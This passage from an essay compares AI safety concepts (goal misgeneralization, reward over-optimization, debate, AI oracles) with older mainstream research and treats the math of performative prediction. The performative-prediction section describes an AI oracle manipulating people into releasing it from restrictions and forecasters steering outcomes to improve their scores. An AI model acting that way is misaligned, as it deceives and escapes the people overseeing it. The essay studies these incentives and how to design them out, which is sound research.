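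| Specification gaming and reward shaping | Amodei and colleagues cite neither the bicycle experiment nor the shaping theorem | Krakovna and colleagues restate the theorem in 2020 |
| Reward model over-optimization and offline model-based optimization | Gao and colleagues cite neither the design papers nor *The Optimizer's Curse* | A 2025 review of the design field cites Skalse and colleagues |
| Mesa-optimization and meta-learning | Hubinger and colleagues cite three meta-learning papers | Von Oswald and colleagues cite both literatures |
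| Truth probes and probing classifiers | Burns and colleagues cite no research on probing classifiers | Farquhar and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio |
| Superposition and disentanglement | Olah's group mentions disentanglement without a citation in 2020 and discusses it more fully in 2022 | Casper compares the two literatures in 2023 |
| Activation patching and causal mediation analysis | Nanda's guide credits a 2022 paper, not the 2020 ones | Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the 2020 papers |
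| Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions | The developers knew Geiger's work but say they forgot to cite it | A 2023 comparison covers both |
| Debate and computational argumentation | Irving and colleagues cite no argumentation research | Kovařík and Carey discuss Dung in 2019 |
| Side-effect avoidance and safe reinforcement learning | Amodei and colleagues cite García and Fernández | Achiam and colleagues cite Amodei |

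Separate vocabularies don't explain every gap in the middle column, since some of these authors knew the work they left out. The debate and over-optimization papers could have omitted the older work because it used different names, but nothing in the record shows whether that was the reason.

### Searching without the new name

A researcher who suspects that an idea has an older name can look for it by describing the mechanism without the new term. "Goal misgeneralization" might become "the model relies on a feature that predicted the right answer in training but not afterwards", which leads to "spurious correlations" and "shortcuts". "Reward model" might become "a program that scores generated text the way people would", which leads to evaluation metrics. The researcher can then search for each of these names, since a search for only one may miss most of the papers.

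Swanson and Smalheiser partly automated this kind of search. Their program, ARROWSMITH, takes the titles from two sets of articles and lists the words that occur in both, excluding about 5,000 uninformative words. A specialist then decides which shared words point to a real connection. The program can also suggest a second literature when the user has only one.

A formula is often a better clue than a word, because people who rename the quantities usually keep the same algebra. The KL penalty for language models and conditioning by adaptive sampling for proteins both lead to a known distribution multiplied by a second factor and rescaled. Search engines handle symbols badly, so it helps to put the formula into words or work through a small case. For example, drawing one of Tai's rectangles with a triangle on top produces a trapezoid, and searching for "area under a curve trapezoid" finds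 the trapezoidal rule.

Someone who starts with Langosco and colleagues' paper can go back through its references to Geirhos and colleagues, or forward through the papers that cite it to Steinmann's survey, which lists several more names. Searching for a third paper that cites both literatures can also help. These methods fail when nobody has connected the two literatures yet, as with fish oil.

The quickest way to find earlier work may sometimes be to ask someone from the other field. One commenter on Krueger's post pointed out that scientists may know about a concern under different terminology without debating it publicly, and no index will contain that knowledge. The question should describe the mechanism rather than rely on its name, because a meta-learning specialist asked about "mesa-optimizers" could truthfully say they have never heard of them.

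Authors can make their papers easier to find in all these searches. The guide *Title, abstract and keywords* recommends using the terms most common in the related literature and putting the most important ones early in the abstract.

### How well machines search

Language models can compare texts by meaning, so in principle they can find related work that uses different terms. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

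Wulff and Mata used this method in 2025 to look for jingles and jangles among psychological questionnaires. They found that the similarity of the texts helps predict how closely people's answers correlate. However, two machine learning papers may have closely matching abstracts only because they share a topic.

Such searches have been useful in mathematics. In October 2025, researchers using GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems posed by Paul Erdős that a website still listed as open. An OpenAI executive announced that the model had found solutions to unsolved problems, but Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. AI systems have since solved many open problems themselves. In the literature search, it helped that each Erdős problem has an exact statement, so a mathematician can check line by line whether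 an old theorem answers it. Comparing "goal misgeneralization" with "shortcut learning" is harder because it requires first choosing between definitions.

*Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested how well a system finds the sources that review articles cite. Favoring newer papers or more highly cited ones generally made the system find fewer of these sources. Sorting search results by date or popularity may therefore make it harder to find an older name for a concept.

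*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) gave three AI tools the same 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings thunderstorms to north-western Europe. The benchmark classed 18 of the articles as substantial and the other 84 as passing mentions.

| Tool | Articles cited | Share of the 18 substantial articles cited | Share of its citations that were substantial |
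| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 79 | 100% | 23% |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 89% | 39% |
| Codex | 27 | 72% | 48% |

Claude missed nothing important, but it did so by citing most of the collection. Only 23% of its citations were substantial, slightly better than the 18% expected from picking articles at random. Codex was more selective but missed five substantial articles, four of them from 2020 or later. Which fault is worse depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether an idea is new can discard false matches, though this takes time, but has no way to notice a paper that the tool left out. The test supplied the articles, so it doesn't show how well the tools would have found them.

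When language models choose citations, they favour older and more famous work. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared their choices with those of human authors. For citations that contrast a paper with earlier work, some models chose works about three years older than the ones people chose. For citations that support a claim, the models chose works with roughly four times as many citations. The preference for older work does no harm in a search for predecessors, but the preference for famous work does, because a predecessor may be as little known as Gelman's 2007 paper on the optimizer's curse.

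## Wasted effort or independent confirmation

A second group that reaches an old result by a new route may give everyone a better reason to believe it. Duplicated work wastes time when the group repeats an old mistake instead.

Rediscovery wastes effort when a researcher spends six months on a method that already exists and could have spent them on something new. This waste was part of Casper's complaint about interpretability research. The failures of contrast-consistent search may be an example. People who knew the probing literature might have looked for them sooner, although none of its standard tests would have caught them all. People who rediscover an idea can also miss what its first discoverers learned later, as when Tai's readers got a formula without its error bound.

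### Multiple discovery and robustness

The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had between three and nine. Merton thought this redundancy was useful, because a discovery is less likely to get lost if several people make it. Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity, for instance, had little influence until other botanists reached similar results around 1900.

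Merton's cases are evidence about how discoveries happen, not about whether they are true. Two people can make the same mistake.

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that a result is more likely to be true if several independent ways of measuring or deriving it agree. He called such results robust, which is another meaning of that word. In the early 20th century, for example, Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, and they roughly agreed, which would have been an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

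Wimsatt also warned about agreement that only looks independent. Several mathematical models seemed to show that natural selection between groups of animals hardly ever matters. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade pointed out that the models shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

### When two findings count as two

Suppose a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and a study of it gives a positive result 60% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false. A positive result then makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis, a probability of 75%. A second, independent study with a positive result triples the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%.

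Now suppose that both studies use the same benchmark or rely on the same assumption, and that because of this there is a probability r that the second study simply repeats the first one's result. Two positive results then favour the hypothesis by

3 × [r + 0.6(1 − r)] / [r + 0.2(1 − r)]

| Chance that the second study only repeats the first | Combined odds | Probability that the hypothesis is true |
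| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 10% | 6.9 to 1 | 87% |
| 50% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 90% | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| 100% | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The odds fall quickly at first, so even a little dependence matters.

Two studies are independent in the relevant sense if someone who already knew whether the hypothesis was true could not predict one result any better by knowing the other. In practice, the studies need different data and different ways of measuring, and must not rely on the same doubtful assumption. Neither group should have decided what to publish based on whether its results agreed with the other's.

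A team that has read a paper can still provide independent evidence about its claim by testing it on new data. Two teams that have never heard of each other don't provide independent evidence if they both analyse the same flawed dataset, so separate vocabularies don't guarantee independence.

Two names for an idea also don't mean that two separate results support it. Geirhos et al. and Shah et al. both discuss the 2018 study of a pneumonia detector that recognized which hospital an X-ray came from. Counting that study once as a shortcut and once as goal misgeneralization would count the same experiment twice.

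The work on over-optimization comes closer to independent confirmation. Brookes and colleagues found that searching against a learned model can produce proteins with high predicted but low true fluorescence, and Gao and colleagues found much the same with language models. The two groups used different data and search methods, but both assumed that a fitted model could stand in for the truth, and that assumption could be wrong.

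### New words for old ideas

A new description of a known idea can be valuable even if it adds no new facts. You can use Newton's laws to work out how fast a child is going at the bottom of a frictionless slide, but using them directly means following the forces along every bend. The later concept of potential energy gives the answer in one line. If the slide is 5 metres high and gravity is about 10 m/s², the speed is √(2 × 10 × 5) = 10 metres per second, whatever the slide's shape. Lagrange and Hamilton similarly reformulated all of mechanics, and physicists later built much of quantum theory on their versions.

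Reformulating an idea helps because nobody sees all the consequences of what they know, and a new version can reach people who never absorbed the older one. That is a good reason to rename concepts, but it doesn't do much to justify working in isolation from earlier research. Lagrange knew Newton's mechanics very well when he reformulated it, and readers can benefit from both versions of an idea only if somebody tells them that the two are the same.

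Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, defends a degree of isolation. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), he argues that safety researchers put too much effort into translating their ideas for the mainstream. (An ontology here is a field's set of basic concepts.) Safety researchers thought in terms of mesa-optimizers, inner alignment and "situational awareness", a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Mainstream researchers assumed that an agent's goals came from its reward function, so their thinking had no natural place even for giving an AI system an instruction in plain English.

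Then language models began to follow instructions and show knowledge about themselves. Ngo counts both as cases where the safety community's concepts described the new systems better. He thinks mainstream researchers have since adopted these concepts without a clear account of, for example, why models follow instructions.

Ngo thinks translation was laborious and sometimes made safety researchers more confused. His example is "goal misgeneralization". The name implies that the agent missed a correct way to generalize, but he thinks the deeper problem is that "correct generalization isn't a well-defined concept".

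This complaint about the name is reasonable, but mainstream researchers had already made the same point. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer. Safety researchers who wanted to avoid the confusion could have found help in the literature that Ngo wishes they had paid less attention to.

Ngo now includes one of his own papers among the mistakes. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) restated the case for worrying about misaligned AI in the language of current training methods. They explained that most earlier versions used abstract concepts, which left it unclear whether the arguments applied to modern systems. The project still had some clear benefits, such as connecting situational awareness to an existing test. Ethan Perez and colleagues had asked models about things such as their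 architecture and training, with inconclusive results. Ngo's group found that a version of GPT-4 answered 85% of these questions correctly.

Ngo and colleagues also gave a practical reason to separate failures of capability from failures of goals. An agent might plan with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. Improving the first usually makes the agent more competent, but if the second is biased, the agent also gets better at reaching the wrong outcome.

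Ngo's evidence that the safety vocabulary won is a few examples he picked after the fact. He concedes that mainstream researchers are good at making safety researchers more precise and better read, and that putting "out-of-context reasoning" in machine-learning terms seems to have helped Owain Evans and others do interesting experiments. He also says that training models to follow instructions brought in the concept of a "persona", which fits neither vocabulary.

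The replies to *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* were mostly about other parts of the essay. One commenter supported Ngo's account of "weak-to-strong generalization", an OpenAI project in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The commenter recalled that the project was meant to let mainstream researchers contribute to alignment, and thought it had not succeeded in this.

Leo Gao, who led the work on reward model over-optimization, called the research on personas that Ngo had praised "unfalsifiable just so stories". Another commenter thought that the idea had probably helped guide Evans's research on emergent misalignment. Ngo also considers "scheming" too vague to support clear thinking. A critic replied that researchers already treat it as more than a yes-or-no matter, and that they shouldn't have to settle what "alignment" means before they can use it. The same critic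 worried that dividing safety researchers into camps would polarize them. Nobody defended "goal misgeneralization", but there were so few replies that this is weak evidence of what most researchers think.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can change the thing it forecasts. If a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers will fill it. Different communities have worked on this problem in several rounds, so we can check what each round added.

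Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, replied that an accurate public forecast can still exist. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes ŷ. The forecast comes true if it is a fixed point:

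ŷ = R(ŷ)

If forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, R always has at least one fixed point. R(0) can't be below 0 and R(1) can't be above 1, so the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal line ŷ = y, ends on or below it, and must meet it somewhere.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, approached the problem from AI safety. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. If its reward depends on what happens after people read its answers, it may give answers that manipulate them, perhaps into releasing it from its restrictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" has no such incentive:

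1. At random, and only occasionally, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic scorer waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
2. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

The oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would earn c without a forecast earns 0.7c + 0.6p after a public forecast of p. If c = 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, and publishing this forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The economists' fixed point solves p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5. An investor who wants to know the actual profit would prefer this forecast, because it remains correct after it is published. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept the error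 in exchange for an oracle that has no incentive to influence anyone.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into mainstream machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model does better on the data that it produces:

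θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ_PS)

It is "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest loss when each model faces the data that it produces itself:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

A version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a forecast of p for heads makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.5). The stable forecast is 63.3%, which matches the true probability it produces. But a forecast of 70%, which makes the true probability 65%, has a slightly lower expected squared error (0.230 against 0.232). The 70% forecast is less honest, but it makes the result easier to predict by pushing the coin towards heads.

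Engineers usually respond to changing data by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues proved when this leads to a stable model. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the parameters. Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

where γ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves and β limits how fast its gradient can change. For a forecast of a single number with squared error, the condition becomes ε < 1. In the company example ε is 0.6, so a forecaster who starts at 6 and keeps updating to the latest profit goes to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and the distance to 10.5 shrinks by 40% each time. If ε were 1.2, the forecasts would grow without limit.

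### Honest forecasts and good ones

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, connected the work on oracles to performative prediction. A strictly proper scoring rule, such as squared error, rewards a forecaster most for reporting their real belief if the report doesn't affect the outcome. They proved that when the report can affect the outcome, every such rule fails in some cases, even when there is exactly one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best score is almost never a fixed point, as in the example of the 70% forecast for the coin.

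For questions with two possible answers, a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes then become very unequal. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five possible answers, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

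Honest forecasts can still lead to bad outcomes. In one example, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run would match it. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so a system scored this way has no reason to choose the forecast that makes a run unlikely over the one that makes it likely.

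Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training that leads to stable forecasts, such as the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied. The system then doesn't choose a fixed point to improve its score. Chance still affects the result, because in the bank example retraining ends at 10% if it starts from a forecast below 60%, and at 90% if it starts from one above 60%.

Perdomo and colleagues had shown that adding a penalty to the loss can bring stable and optimal models closer together. This mainstream remedy did not carry over to scoring rules, where the same penalty would reward dishonest forecasts even when forecasts do not affect the outcome.

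Perdomo (2025) returned to the question from 1954 in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani had proved that accurate forecasts exist but had not shown how to find them. Perdomo gives an efficient method that works even if outcomes respond to forecasts in sudden jumps, because the forecaster may randomize. Suppose an event happens whenever the forecast is below 50% and never otherwise. No single forecast is accurate, but someone who says 49% and 51% equally often is right on average.

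He also shows that such accuracy can be worthless. An event might be certain after any forecast above 50%, impossible after any below 50%, and equally likely to happen or not after a forecast of exactly 50%. A forecaster who always says 50% would then be perfectly calibrated but tell people nothing, even though a forecast of 100% would have been right every time.

### What earlier contact would have saved

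In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues cited sociological work on "performativity", but not the 1954 papers or Armstrong and O'Rourke. The omission probably did little harm. Two of the team, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, later explained how the 2020 paper goes beyond the 1954 theorem. The economists considered one public forecast of one total, while a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may change their characteristics in response. The model may also be too simple to predict perfectly, which is one reason stable and optimal models can differ. The 1954 theorem could have provided a simple argument that stable forecasts exist, but not the results on retraining.

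On the safety side, two of the researchers behind the 2023 paper posted an early version of its argument on a forum in December 2022, as *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points*. A month later, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson thanked Alexander Pan for telling them about performative prediction. By May 2023, in their paper with Oesterheld and Emery Cooper, they had identified which of their results had mainstream counterparts. If they learned of performative prediction between the two posts, as the dates suggest, any duplicated effort was small.

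Delay may have done more harm than wasted effort. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether oracles would have an incentive to report fixed points, even though the mainstream definitions were published in 2020. A safety researcher who had read them then could have asked the question almost three years sooner.

The two fields have since cited each other's work. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Armstrong and O'Rourke with raising the concern about oracles and Perdomo and colleagues with making it rigorous. It proposes having several forecasters compete, which removes the incentive to steer outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of performative prediction, cites that paper.

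Every paper here assumes that forecasts change the world, so none of this mathematics confirms it. The two 1954 papers don't count as independent evidence either, since both relied on fixed-point theorems. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a 2003 study of actual markets by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, which found that a famous formula for pricing stock options became more accurate because traders used it. The 2026 paper also argues that institutions should keep responding to the effects of their predictions instead of searching for a stable model that would let them stop.
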